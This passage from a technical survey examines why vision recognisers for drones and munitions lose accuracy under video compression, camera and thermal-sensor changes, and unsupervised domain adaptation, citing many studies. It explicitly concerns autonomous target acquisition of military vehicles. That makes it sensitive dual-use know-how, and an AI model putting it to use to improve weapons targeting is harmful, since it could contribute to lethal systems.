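where cᵢ is the region's size in bytes and λ is the price of a byte. The weight w is 1 for high quality, 0.6 for low quality and 0 for leaving the region out, which also costs no bytes. A region with several doubtful detections can therefore be worth sending.

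This method needed 42.4 percent fewer bits than a well-tuned confidence threshold and 77.3 percent fewer than whole-image compression for the same accuracy on tiny objects. But for the same AP over all object sizes, it needed 25.4 percent more bits than the threshold, because it dropped large regions first. Encoding took 340 milliseconds per image on a workstation, including detection, compared with 103 for encoding the whole image. The method also codes each frame separately, so it doesn't use prediction between frames to save bits.

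A drone can instead send low-quality video of the whole scene and add sharp stills of selected objects. Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision*, added such stills to a 0.8 Mbps video stream, and the stills used 1.5 to 3.1 percent of the total bitrate. The pilot used one video and measured the classifier's confidence, so it does not show whether recognition became more accurate. The system also selected objects from the compressed video, so a target erased by compression would not get a still.

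A simpler method is to send only selected whole frames. In *Adaptive Data Transport Mechanism for UAV Surveillance Missions in Lossy Environments* (2024), learned frame selection raised F1 by about 45 percent over random selection when the link could carry half the data. The ground station filled the gaps by interpolation, which cannot show a target that appeared only in a missing frame.

Codecs designed for machines preserve the features that a network uses, even if the picture looks worse to people. Qi and colleagues compared several learned codecs on 200 VisDrone images. Adapt-ICMH, designed for both machines and people, needed 20.5 percent fewer bits than the standard AVIF codec for the same accuracy on tiny objects. A learned codec designed for human viewers saved more, at 35.0 percent. None of the learned codecs were trained on aerial images, so the results may understate how well they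 can perform. Adapt-ICMH also used over 9 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than many small drones have.

### Recognition on board

A recogniser on the drone can process the camera's images before they are compressed and send only its results. In *Semantics First, Pixels Later* (2026), a stream of object tracks took about 2 kbps, hundreds of times less than usable video needs. Over a 10 kbps link, 99 percent of the packets arrived within half a second, but at 1 kbps only 56 percent arrived before the video ended.

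Short event records also survived packet loss well. A language model that answered questions about the video from these records was 73.9 percent accurate without loss and 72.2 percent accurate when 40 percent of the packets were lost. However, it was 62.3 percent accurate with an empty table of records, so many of the questions did not depend on the records.

The main drawback of running recognition on board is a weaker recogniser, because a small drone has little computing power. On VisDrone validation images, Qi and colleagues measured an average precision (AP) of 16.7 for a very small detector and 24.8 for a medium-sized one. For tiny objects, the scores were 2.0 and 5.1. In the tests by Rudol and colleagues, the two lightest detectors lost little accuracy under compression but scored below the others throughout. A drone with a usable link of 1 to 2.5 Mbps may therefore do better to send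 video to a larger detector on the ground. Sending only results also leaves the operator without an image to check, unless the drone stores the image or sends a still with the results.

Images processed onboard can also be corrupted. *MonoRace* (2026), which describes an autonomous racing drone, reports that electrical interference in the camera cable corrupted between 8 and 75 percent of the images in ten flights. The drone crashed in two of these flights, once after the camera failed completely and once when 75 percent of the images were corrupted.

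## Differences between cameras of the same kind

A recogniser can also lose accuracy when a unit replaces its camera with another that works in the same waveband. Even if the new camera views the same target from the same place, its lens, detector and software produce a different image.

Cost is one reason to train a model on images from one camera and use it with another. In *Autonomous Target Acquisition (ATA) Tech Showcase*, a US Air Force Research Laboratory presentation, Gray (2023) contrasts expendable munitions, which carry cheap sensors and a small processor, with reusable reconnaissance and fire-control platforms, which can carry what Gray calls "exquisite" sensors. Most labelled images probably come from the better sensors, because the reusable platforms bring their recordings home and a munition is destroyed in use. A developer may then have to train a model on those images and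 use it on a munition.

### Lenses, colour filters and bit depth

No lens focuses perfectly. Coma smears a point into a comet shape, and astigmatism focuses horizontal and vertical lines at different distances. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) tested 70 networks on a million images with simulated lens faults. Accuracy varied strongly with the type of fault, and results for the simple disc-shaped blur common in such tests were poor predictors of results for the other faults. Production tolerances can also make two cameras of the same model differ, and heat can change a lens during use. Distortion, which bends straight lines near the edge of the frame, does less permanent harm because software can largely reverse it once someone has measured the lens.

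Colour depends on the filters over the detector. In colour channel c, a pixel records

x_c = ∫ L(λ) S_c(λ) dλ,

where L(λ) is the light arriving at wavelength λ and S_c(λ) is the camera's sensitivity to it. Two cameras with different filters therefore record different colours for the same vehicle. Most of this difference is training mismatch, but some can be information loss. If two paints give the same three values in one camera, no software can tell them apart in its images, although another camera might.

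*RAWild* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) treats the difference between cameras as a separate gain for each colour plus some mixing between colours. The gains can vary by a factor of three or more across sensors and light sources, while the mixing is at most 10 to 20 percent. Cameras also differ in bit depth, which sets the number of brightness levels they can record. Liu and colleagues trained detectors on raw images, which have had little or no processing. Accuracy dropped sharply when they shifted the colour temperature, exposure or bit depth of the test images.

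Switching between similar consumer cameras does less harm. In *RAW-Adapter* (2025), changing from the colour response of an iPhone XS Max to that of an iPhone X lowered an ordinary model's score from 57.6 to 54.2. *UniISP* (2026) trained its image-processing method on raw low-light images from a Sony camera and tested it on those from a Nikon. Detection AP was 32.1, only 2.1 points below the raw-image baseline.

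### Five phones and one screen

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) used five phones to photograph the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, displayed on a computer screen in a darkened room. One network classified all the photographs. Its accuracy was between 59 and 64 percent for every phone, but for 14 to 17 percent of the pictures, it was right with at least one phone and wrong with at least one other. Cidon and colleagues call this share instability. They then changed parts of the system one at a time.

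| What changed | Versions compared | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| Program that processed the raw image | 2 | 14.1% |
| File format | 4 | 9.7% |
| JPEG quality | 3 | 7.6% |
| Phone processor and operating system | 5 | 0.6% |

Image processing mattered most among these factors, even though the experiment compared only two programs and instability tends to rise with the number of versions compared. But those programs, Adobe Photoshop and ImageMagick, may differ from each other more than two phones' built-in software does. Cidon and colleagues did not test lenses or detectors separately. When they processed raw images from two phones with the same program, instability between the phones fell by only about a tenth. The lenses and detectors may therefore matter more than the table suggests, although phones may also alter an image before saving it as "raw".

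A few images from the new camera can considerably reduce instability between cameras. After ordinary retraining on photographs from a Samsung phone, instability between that phone and an iPhone was 7.2 percent. Cidon and colleagues then added a penalty to the training error whenever the network computed different features for photographs of the same kind of object from the two phones. With ten iPhone photographs per class, instability fell to 4.2 percent, close to the 3.9 percent achieved with the full set.

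### Processing the same drone images in twelve ways

*Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (2022) isolates the effect of image processing more fully, using raw drone images of cars. The study combined three methods of demosaicing, two of sharpening and two of noise removal into twelve processing pipelines. It trained a network on the output of each pipeline and tested each network on the output of all twelve, scoring the results by intersection over union.

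The average score was 0.71 when training and test images came from the same pipeline and 0.65 when they came from different ones. Networks trained and tested on the same pipeline did well, so the loss of 0.06 comes almost entirely from the mismatch between training and test pipelines. Changing only the demosaicing method lowered one network's score from 0.70 to 0.67 or 0.66.

Standard artificial corruptions, such as added noise and blur, lowered the average much further, to 0.49. Only one training pipeline was among the best three in both tests, so a developer who chose a model by its resistance to artificial corruption could choose the wrong one for a change of camera software.

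All twelve pipelines used the same tone curve, which may matter more than the steps that differed between them. In *ISP4ML* (2019), tone mapping improved classification accuracy by 5.8 percent, while the benefit of noise removal was doubtful.

### Exposure

Exposure settings caused the largest losses in these experiments. To build ImageNet-ES, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 pictures on a screen and took 202,000 photographs of them with one camera (*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*). They varied the room light, shutter speed, aperture and ISO, which sets how strongly the camera amplifies the signal. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the eleven networks.

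| Network | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

The best setting restored most of the lost accuracy without retraining, so photographing a screen does little harm in itself. However, Baek and colleagues chose that setting from the test results, which a camera in use could not do. The manual settings are also extreme. The brightest produces an image about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest, so some photographs contain almost no usable detail.

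Eight of the eleven networks did worse with automatic exposure than they did on average with manual settings. A bright screen in a dark room may have distorted the camera's light-meter reading. Retraining ResNet-50 partly on real photographs taken with varied settings raised its average accuracy across the manual settings from 49.6 to 55.8 percent.

A second collection, ImageNet-ES Diverse, was made by photographing printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) report that twelve networks averaged 90.7 percent accuracy on the original images and 34.2 percent on photographs taken with automatic exposure. Taking a photograph at each of the 27 settings and keeping the one that gave the network its highest confidence raised accuracy to 59.8 percent. The 27 photographs took 2.4 seconds to capture, which is too long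 for a moving target. Using only the 18 fastest settings cut the time to 0.16 seconds but lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy from 39.6 to 31.4 percent, compared with 19.9 percent with automatic exposure. The method can also fail if a network is confident in a wrong answer.

Both collections vary the settings of one camera, so they do not measure the effect of changing to another camera model. They do show that two identical cameras with different exposure software could give very different results.

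### From one satellite to another

A model trained on images from one commercial satellite can work well on images from a similar one. *SwiftGS* (2026) trained a model to estimate the height of the ground and buildings from WorldView-3 images, then tested it on WorldView-2 and GeoEye-1 images without retraining. Its errors rose by only 8 to 12 percent, but height estimation may depend less on colour and fine texture than recognition does.

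A larger change of sensor can degrade recognition much more. In *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model*, Du, Del Prete and colleagues (2025) applied a model trained on images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites to images from the Australian satellite Kanyini. It classified only 39.8 percent of image tiles correctly as cloudy or clear. After retraining on labelled Kanyini images it reached 97.2 percent, so nearly all the errors came from the mismatch between the two sets of images. The same change of satellite slightly improved flood detection. The GSD also rose from between 10 and 20 m to 75 m, and the study does not separate the effect of this from the effects of differences in colour bands, calibration and noise. *GeoCrossBench* (2025) found more generally that large pretrained satellite models transfer poorly to bands and sensors absent from their training data.

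### Why thermal cameras differ from frame to frame

Mid-wave cameras usually have cooled detectors that count photons, while most long-wave cameras have uncooled microbolometers. Replacing an expensive cooled camera with a cheap uncooled one therefore often changes the waveband as well as the noise and the blur of moving objects.

Each element of a thermal detector responds slightly differently to the same heat. A simple model of element i is

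xᵢ = aᵢL + bᵢ,

where L is the arriving radiation and aᵢ and bᵢ are the element's own gain and offset. As the camera's temperature changes, these values drift and a fixed pattern appears over the image. To correct it, many cameras briefly close a shutter, record its even surface and update the offsets. The video stops for a moment and is then cleaner than before, so image quality can change during a flight even if the scene does not.

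Automatic gain control adds another change. The detector typically records 12 to 16 bits per pixel, and the camera compresses them to 8. *Online Photometric Calibration of Automatic Gain Thermal Infrared Cameras* (2020) describes a common form, in which the coldest and hottest points in each frame set the scale:

pixel value = 255 × (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min).

Suppose the detector's readings in a frame run from 3,000 to 3,400, with a vehicle at 3,300 and the ground around it at 3,200. The vehicle has a pixel value of 191 and the ground 128. If a fire with a reading of 5,000 enters the frame, their values fall to 38 and 26, although neither has changed temperature. The vehicle and ground may then look different from those in the recogniser's training images. Detail can also be lost. A panel that reads 5 units higher than the rest of the vehicle was about 3 grey levels brighter before the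 fire and is now less than 1 level brighter, so rounding may erase the difference.

In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) show a detector losing a drone just after a sudden change in contrast, although the drone was still visible. They attribute the change in contrast to gain control. This is a single example, and they did not measure how often such failures occur.

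### Two thermal cameras on the same flights

Lenhard and colleagues also compared two long-wave cameras that filmed the same drone flights, a FLIR that records 640 × 480 pixels and an InfraTec that records 1024 × 768. They trained on videos from a harbour and tested on videos from a university campus. The table gives AP at an overlap threshold of 0.25.

| Trained on | Tested on FLIR | Tested on InfraTec |
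|---|---|---|
| FLIR | 0.625 | 0.459 |
| InfraTec | 0.614 | 0.690 |
| Both | 0.692 | 0.619 |

The detector trained on FLIR images scored 0.231 lower on InfraTec images than one trained on InfraTec images, a loss of a third. In the other direction, the loss was only 0.011. This smaller loss may understate the mismatch, because the detector trained on FLIR images scored only 0.625 on them, while one trained on a different long-wave collection scored 0.751. It is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on a better camera will work well on a poorer one. The cameras also had different viewpoints and fields of view, and the experiment cannot show whether optics, resolution or processing caused the losses.

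Some thermal cameras display heat in false colour. Detectors trained on greyscale thermal images scored below 0.1 on a false-colour dataset, while a detector trained on that dataset did well on several greyscale datasets. The datasets also differ in scenery and viewing angle, so colour may not explain the whole difference.

*Contrastive Learning and Cycle Consistency-based Transductive Transfer Learning for Target Annotation* (2024) tested transfer from mid-wave to long-wave images of military vehicles. The data contain 461 image pairs, with 572 views of targets in seven classes at distances of 1 to 4 km. A classifier trained with long-wave labels was 93.7 percent accurate, and the best one adapted without those labels reached 80.0 percent. The study gives no score for an unadapted classifier, so the share of lost accuracy that adaptation recovered is unknown. The test set has only about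 114 views, so each one changes accuracy by nearly a percentage point. Both cameras used photon detectors, so the results do not cover a change from a cooled camera to a microbolometer.

Few public datasets show military targets through several cameras at once. The US Army's widely used DSIAC collection has visible and mid-wave video of ten vehicles, but it is not designed for comparing two cameras in the same band. Testing Gray's contrast directly would require footage of the same vehicles recorded at the same time by a munition's camera and a reconnaissance camera, and no such public dataset seems to exist.

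### Calibration and physical units

Calibration can remove some differences between cameras by converting pixel values to physical units. For a visible camera with a linear response,

L = (x − x_dark) / (k × t),

where x is the raw pixel value, x_dark is its value with no light, t is the exposure time, k is the camera's measured sensitivity and L is the radiance, the amount of light arriving from the scene. Two cameras with different exposure times then give similar values for the same surface. Thermal cameras need a more elaborate version because their response depends on their own temperature. For *StarDICE IV* (2025), an astronomy project, researchers calibrated an uncooled camera for these effects and added an external surface of even temperature to correct differences between pixels.

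The conversion needs raw data, which many cameras do not provide. *A Survey on Infrared Image and Video Sets* (2022) explains that most contrast enhancement is irreversible, so a developer with only 8-bit video usually cannot recover the original measurements. Calibration also cannot restore detail lost to a blurred lens or a saturated pixel. It does not make cameras with different filters equivalent, since each still measures a different mixture of wavelengths. Mid-wave and long-wave cameras can give different results even after conversion to temperature, because emissivity and reflected sunlight differ between the bands.

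Physical units may also be a poor input for a network. In *Thermal Chameleon* (2024), thermal detectors did worse on raw images than on images rescaled to 8 bits, and a learned tone mapping improved their scores by 4 to 6 percent. Raw values often occupy a small part of the available range, and *ISP4ML* found that such uneven distributions reduce accuracy. In that study, switching between visible-light cameras also reduced accuracy less with processed images than with raw ones. A sensible approach would be to calibrate each camera, then apply the same tone mapping to the images from all of them, with limits fixed across frames.

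## Unsupervised domain adaptation and its record

Calibration can remove only the camera differences that an engineer has measured, and a new camera often comes with new terrain, seasons and vehicle types. Unsupervised domain adaptation deals with all these changes at once by training a model on labelled images from the training domain and unlabelled images from the deployment domain. Unlabelled images are easy to collect because every flight produces thousands of frames, whereas labelling requires someone to find and identify each vehicle.

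### A bound on the error in deployment

In 2010 the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a bound on how badly a model can do in a new domain. For a model h that sorts images into two classes,

e_use(h) ≤ e_train(h) + ½ d + λ.

Here e_train and e_use are the model's error rates in the training and deployment domains. The distance d is defined so that ½ d is the largest difference between the two domains in how often any two models of the same type disagree. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of its error rates in the two domains that a single model of this type can achieve. If e_train is 5 percent, ½ d is 10 percent and λ is 3 percent, the error in deployment is at most 18 percent.

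Most adaptation methods reduce d while keeping e_train low. A developer can measure e_train with existing labels and estimate d from unlabelled images, but measuring λ requires labels from the deployment domain. λ is large when the deployment images lack the necessary detail, because then no model can do well on them. It is also large when the same feature means different things in the two domains. For large networks, the bound is usually too loose to predict a score.

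### Matching features

A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and bases its decision on them. The simplest adaptation methods make the statistics of these features agree across domains. At each training step, correlation alignment (CORAL) takes a batch of images from each domain and adds a penalty to the ordinary training error:

L_match = ‖m_train − m_use‖² + ‖C_train − C_use‖².

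Here m is the average of the features in a batch and C is their covariance matrix, which measures how the features vary together. Training changes the network until the two batches have similar averages and covariances.

Domain-adversarial training uses a second network, the domain classifier D, instead of fixed statistics. D estimates the probability that the features f(x) come from a deployment image. Its error over a batch of B images is

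L_dom = −(1/B) Σ [zᵢ log D(f(xᵢ)) + (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − D(f(xᵢ)))],

where zᵢ is 1 for a deployment image and 0 for a training image. The domain classifier learns to lower L_dom. Before the gradient of L_dom reaches the feature layers, the software reverses its sign and multiplies it by a weight β. Those layers therefore learn to minimise

L_task − β L_dom,

where L_task is the recognition error on labelled images. This favours features that help recognition without revealing the domain. If the domain classifier can only guess, D is 0.5 for every image and L_dom is log 2, or about 0.69. Nuisance disentanglement, the method that Wu and colleagues tested on drone images, applies the same idea to flight conditions.

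Aligning the features of two domains can pair the wrong classes, even when the match is perfect. Suppose a network reduces each image to one number, the brightness of the vehicle relative to the ground. In the training domain, half the vehicles are lorries with a value of −1 and half are tanks with a value of +1. A new camera reverses the contrast, so lorries have a value of +1 and tanks −1. The two domains still have identical averages and covariances, and no domain classifier can tell them apart, but a recogniser that makes no errors in training will misclassify every vehicle in deployment. In the bound, e_train and d are both zero, but λ is 1, or 100 percent.

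Different class proportions can cause a milder version of this failure. Suppose half the training vehicles are tanks, but only 10 percent of the deployment vehicles are. If the features match perfectly, a recogniser that makes no errors in training will call half the deployment vehicles tanks. At least 40 percent of the deployment vehicles must then be lorries mislabelled as tanks. An unadapted recogniser with 75 percent accuracy would do better.

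### Self-training, image translation and test-time adaptation

Self-training uses the model's own predictions as labels. The usual version has two copies of one network, a teacher and a student:

1. Train the network on labelled images from the training domain, then copy it to make the teacher and the student.
2. Run the teacher on unlabelled deployment images and keep its confident predictions as pseudo-labels.
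3. Train the student on strongly altered copies of those images with the pseudo-labels, and on the real labelled images.
4. Move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's: θ_teacher ← αθ_teacher + (1 − α)θ_student.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. α is commonly set to 0.999, which makes the teacher roughly an average of the student's weights over the last thousand training steps, so its predictions are steadier.

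*Align and Distill* (Kay, Haucke and colleagues, 2024) compared self-training with adversarial alignment on street images with artificial fog. The unadapted detector had an AP50 of 59.1. Alignment raised it to 61.7, self-training to 63.7 and the two together to 63.9, so alignment added almost nothing to self-training. Leaving the labelled training images out of step 3 lowered AP50 from 64.5 to 59.3.

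Self-training can also reinforce the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher confidently labels storage tanks as ships, the student learns to do the same. A stricter confidence threshold removes some false labels but also discards correct ones. *VFM-Guided Semi-Supervised Detection Transformer under Source-Free Constraints for Remote Sensing Object Detection* (Han, Wang and Chen, 2025) compared thresholds for a satellite-image detector that also had real labels for 5 percent of the deployment images. AP50 was 70.6 at a threshold of 0.2, 75.6 at 0.4 and 70.3 at 0.5.

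Image translation changes the images instead of the features. A generator converts labelled training images to the style of the deployment domain, and the detector trains on the converted images with the original boxes. CycleGAN does this without matching pairs of images. It trains one generator for each direction and requires an image translated to the other domain and back to resemble the original. The labels become wrong if a generator erases a small vehicle or adds a new one. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, found that GLIGEN, a generator that takes a layout of boxes as input, often added cars outside the boxes or left boxes empty.

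Test-time adaptation adjusts the model during use. The simplest form recalculates the averages and standard deviations that the network uses to normalise its features. Suppose a feature had an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in training, and a new camera halves all its values. Normalising with the new average of 5 and standard deviation of 2 cancels the change. But if the last hundred frames show only open sea, the new statistics reflect the sea as much as the camera. Other versions update the network to make its outputs more confident, which can reinforce errors, as self-training does. After any of these changes, the recogniser is no longer exactly the one that passed its acceptance test.

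### Results on satellite and aerial images

A fair comparison uses the same model for the baseline, the adapted model and the ceiling, and few studies of overhead images provide all three. Han and colleagues provide them for a change of satellite imagery. Fang and colleagues, funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, provide them for cars in aerial photographs, but give only a minimum for the ceiling. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of land-use recognition in satellite images. The first four rows of the table give AP50, and the last three give accuracy in the lowest-scoring region of the world.

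| Change | Adaptation method | Baseline | Adapted | Ceiling | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xView to DOTA (Han and colleagues) | Self-training | 51.2 | 60.7 | 82.3 | 31% |
| New Zealand to Utah (Fang and colleagues) | Adversarial alignment | 53.1 | 49.2 | at least 78.8 | below 0 |
| New Zealand to Utah (Fang and colleagues) | Image translation | 63.2 | 56.0 | at least 88.9 | below 0 |
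| DOTA to Utah (Fang and colleagues) | Image translation | 57.6 | 60.8 | at least 88.9 | at most 10% |
| Earlier to later years (Sagawa and colleagues) | Self-training in rounds | 34.8 | 37.8 | 58.7 | 13% |
| Earlier to later years (Sagawa and colleagues) | Adversarial alignment | 34.8 | 34.6 | 58.7 | −1% |
| Earlier to later years (Sagawa and colleagues) | Matching statistics | 34.8 | 34.1 | 58.7 | −3% |

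Han and colleagues' test comes closest to a change of sensor. The xView images come from one satellite, WorldView-3, with a GSD of about 0.3 m, while the DOTA images come mainly from Google Earth, with GSDs from 0.1 to 4.5 m. Self-training recovered 29 percent of the gap for aircraft, 35 percent for storage tanks and 20 percent for ships. Location, camera and resolution all changed together, so the result cannot be attributed to any one of them.

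Fang and colleagues used only images at a GSD of 12.5 cm or rescaled to it, so the large gap between baseline and ceiling comes from differences other than resolution, such as terrain, vehicle types, lighting and camera processing. They tested five unsupervised methods on two changes of location, and nine of the ten scores were lower than the same detector's score without adaptation. Unequal class proportions may have contributed, since vehicles appear in 6.3 percent of the DOTA training tiles but only 0.7 percent of those from Utah.

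Fang and colleagues' method does better but needs some labels. Each deployment image needs a yes or no label for whether it contains a vehicle, and a generator then produces new images with boxes. The method raised one detector's score from 53.1 to 69.3 in the move from New Zealand to Utah images. Answering yes or no takes much less time than drawing boxes, so this may be a practical compromise for a unit with a new camera.

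The land-use test covers a change of years more than a change of sensor, because the training images date from before 2013 and the test images are later. Its ceiling is somewhat inflated, because the fully labelled model was trained on several times as many labelled images. Scores on the earlier years also rose with full labelling, from 60.6 to 65.4, so perhaps 5 of the 24 points between baseline and ceiling came from the extra data.

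None of these studies changes resolution alone. Even so, adaptation brought only modest gains and left large gaps that labelled images did close, so most of the remaining loss was due to training mismatch.

### Audits of published gains

Many papers report much larger gains than these. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, reviewed 49 conference papers on image classification and retested methods from 20 papers under equal conditions. One of the standard tests, OfficeHome, measures adaptation between artwork, clip art, product pictures and photographs of everyday objects. On the most competitive of its twelve tasks, papers from 2021 reported that the best method beat the unadapted baseline by an average of 32.5 points. In the retest, the largest lead on any task was 12.7 points. Averaged over all twelve tasks, the baseline scored 62.6 percent and the best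 method 69.8, and seven of the 29 versions tested did worse than no adaptation.

The retest may be slightly unfair to some methods, because Musgrave and colleagues used the same optimiser and batch size throughout and training sets a fifth smaller than usual. But they also ran a hundred rounds of tuning for each method on each task, far more than most researchers run for a baseline they are trying to beat.

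Kay and colleagues found a similar fault in object detection. Adapted detectors often had the advantage of stronger random alterations to the training images and averaging of the network's weights over time, neither of which requires deployment images. Adding both to the unadapted detector raised its AP50 in artificial fog by 7.2 points, although its training images contained no fog. Earlier papers had credited such gains to adaptation. When every detector had the same settings, none of five published adaptation methods beat the unadapted detector in the transfer from video-game scenes to real streets.

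Differences in architecture distort comparisons in the same way. In the tests by Kay and colleagues, an unadapted detector built on the ResNet-50 network outperformed every adapted detector built on the older VGG network. In newer work on satellite images, Han and colleagues list an adversarial method with an AP50 of 42.7 beside an unadapted baseline of 51.2, but the adversarial method uses an older detector, so readers cannot tell from these scores whether adaptation helped or harmed performance.

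The most serious fault is tuning on deployment labels. An adaptation method has many settings, and its score can rise and fall during training, so someone has to choose which version to keep. Musgrave and colleagues examined the public code for 35 papers and found that 33 used deployment labels at least partly for this choice. Six papers described a label-free procedure, but the code for five of them used the labels. A user with no labels could not repeat those results. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that they also tuned on deployment labels, and describe their scores as an upper bound.

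Sagawa and colleagues avoided this fault by choosing settings on labelled images from a third set of domains, separate from those used for training and testing. Only two of the six methods they tried on land use beat the baseline. For detecting wheat heads in overhead pictures of fields, where places and cameras changed, the baseline scored 50.5 and the two self-training methods scored 42.7 and 49.3. Faulty code probably does not explain these results, since all but one of the same methods beat the baseline on a standard test of adapting from photographs to sketches. The methods could also work on real changes, as pre-training on unlabelled tissue slides from a new hospital raised accuracy from 82.0 to 91.4 percent.

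Later work has partly answered the criticism. Kay and colleagues' improved self-training method, ALDI++, beat the strengthened baseline on all three of their datasets and came within 1 point of the ceiling on two. One of those two uses real sonar video of fish from a new river, so the method's success was not limited to artificial changes. However, ALDI++ still needed labels for tuning, and no one has shown a comparable result for vehicles seen from above.

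### Large pretrained models

Networks pre-trained on huge general image collections have reduced the need for adaptation by raising the baseline. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, measured this with DINOv2, the network that Inkawhich adapted to radar. The task was to label every pixel of street scenes by class, and the ceiling was an intersection over union of about 85%.

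| Labelled training images | Unadapted | Adapted | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synthetic set | 71.8 | 79.8 | 61% |
| Three synthetic sets | 79.7 | 81.5 | 34% |
| One real set | 77.7 | 80.3 | 36% |
| Three real sets | 83.0 | 82.7 | −15% |

Adding two more sets of real labelled images raised the unadapted score by 5.3 points, twice as much as adaptation gained from one set. More unlabelled images made little difference, which Englert and colleagues say agrees with *UDA-Bench* (2024), another standardised comparison. The last percentage in the table is unreliable because the gap was only 2 points.

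Adaptation still partly protected against a poor choice of training data. When Englert and colleagues replaced one of the three synthetic sets with another, the score without adaptation fell from 79.7 to 75.9, but the score with adaptation fell only from 81.5 to 80.8. This matters for military targets because varied labelled images of them are much scarcer than those of streets.

Kay and colleagues saw the same trend in detection. With a stronger, transformer-based detector, only two of six adaptation methods still beat the unadapted detector in fog. Older methods may also need redesigning. Englert and Dubbelman (2025) report in *VFM-UDA++* that a common penalty that keeps features close to those of a pretrained network harmed performance with newer pretrained models until they modified the penalty.

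A pretrained network can also improve adaptation by checking pseudo-labels. Han and colleagues compared each doubtful detection with DINOv2's features for a few labelled examples, and kept the detection if the classes matched. They also trained the detector to produce features similar to DINOv2's. With labels for 1 percent of the deployment images, this raised AP50 from 67.2 to 70.5. DINOv2 runs only during training, so the finished detector is no slower, which suits a small drone.

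General-purpose detectors that take an object's name as input have done badly without aerial training. In Fang and colleagues' tests on cars in Utah, three of them had an AP50 between 8.7 and 17.9, while every detector trained on other aerial images reached 50 or more. Chatbot-style models that accept images also did poorly, but they date from 2025 or earlier and several generations have followed, so their scores no longer show what such models can do. Researchers have largely not measured how pre-training affects the value of adaptation for overhead images.

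### Choosing a model without labels

A developer who adapts a model without deployment labels cannot measure whether it improved. Researchers have proposed substitutes that score a model from its outputs or features alone. One, information maximisation, is

IM = H(p̄) − (1/N) Σ H(pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the model's list of class probabilities for image i, p̄ is the average of these lists over N images, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The score is high when the model is confident about each image and uses all the classes. The recogniser in the reversed-contrast example is fully confident, calls half the vehicles tanks and half lorries, and is always wrong. It receives the highest possible score.

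Musgrave and colleagues tested such substitutes on more than a million measurements from training runs. In one task, networks trained on online shop pictures of office objects were adapted to camera photographs of them, and the best available model was about 95 percent accurate. Selecting by information maximisation gave a model with 80 percent accuracy, close to the 78 percent that the unadapted network reached on a slightly different set of images. Selecting by how tightly the features cluster gave a model with 3.2 percent accuracy, the same as guessing among 31 classes. This measure gives a high score to a model that puts every image in one cluster.

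Some combinations did better, including one method that lost an average of only 3.3 points when its settings were chosen using a substitute called deep embedded validation. But most combinations varied widely between tasks, and a user would not know in advance which would work. Even after Musgrave and colleagues discarded every model worse than the baseline, the correlation between the substitutes and true accuracy averaged below 0.3. The team proposed further substitutes in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022).

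Choosing a model without labels is riskiest when training is unstable. In Han and colleagues' satellite test, the performance of self-training without labels peaked early, then collapsed as false pseudo-labels accumulated. A researcher with labels can stop at the peak and report that score, but a user without them may deploy the collapsed model. Training remained stable when 5 percent of the images had real labels.

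A small set of labels often helps more than a better adaptation method. In the same test, ordinary retraining on 1 percent of the deployment labels gave an AP50 of 64.6, compared with 60.7 for self-training without labels. Combining 5 percent of the labels with self-training and DINOv2 gave 77.5, which closed 85 percent of the gap. In the street scenes, adaptation plus 186 labelled images matched training on the full set of about 3,000 labelled images.

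Musgrave and colleagues argue that anyone with deployment labels should train on them, but a developer also needs to keep some for testing. If a recogniser is 70 percent accurate, testing it on a random sample of 200 labelled targets measures its accuracy to within about 6 points, and 1,000 targets to within about 3. Comparing the adapted and unadapted models on the same targets usually narrows the margin. A test on 200 targets might not confirm a 3-point gain, but it would reveal a collapse in accuracy.

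## Transfer between visible and thermal infrared images

A drone may use a visible camera by day and a thermal one at night, but most labelled images of vehicles were taken in visible light. Developers would therefore like to train a recogniser on visible images and use it on thermal ones. This is a larger change than switching between two visible cameras, because visible and thermal sensors measure different properties of the vehicle.

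### Reflected light and emitted heat

For a matt surface, the radiation that leaves it in the two bands is roughly

V = ρE

H = εB(T) + (1 − ε)B_s.

V is the visible light leaving the surface, E the light that falls on it and ρ the fraction it reflects. H is the thermal radiation leaving the surface, ε the emissivity, B(T) the radiation of an ideal emitter at the surface's temperature T, and B_s the thermal radiation arriving from the surroundings. Temperature appears only in the second equation, which has no term for visible colour. Black and white paint both have an emissivity of about 0.9 in the long-wave band, so camouflage patterns and painted numbers almost vanish in a thermal image. They may reappear faintly in sunshine, because dark paint gets warmer.

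Heat also adds features to a thermal image that a visible image lacks. A running engine warms the panels above it, and driving warms the tyres or tracks. *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-wave Infrared Images using Deep Learning* (2020) notes that the vehicles in a US Army mid-wave collection show uneven heat distribution.

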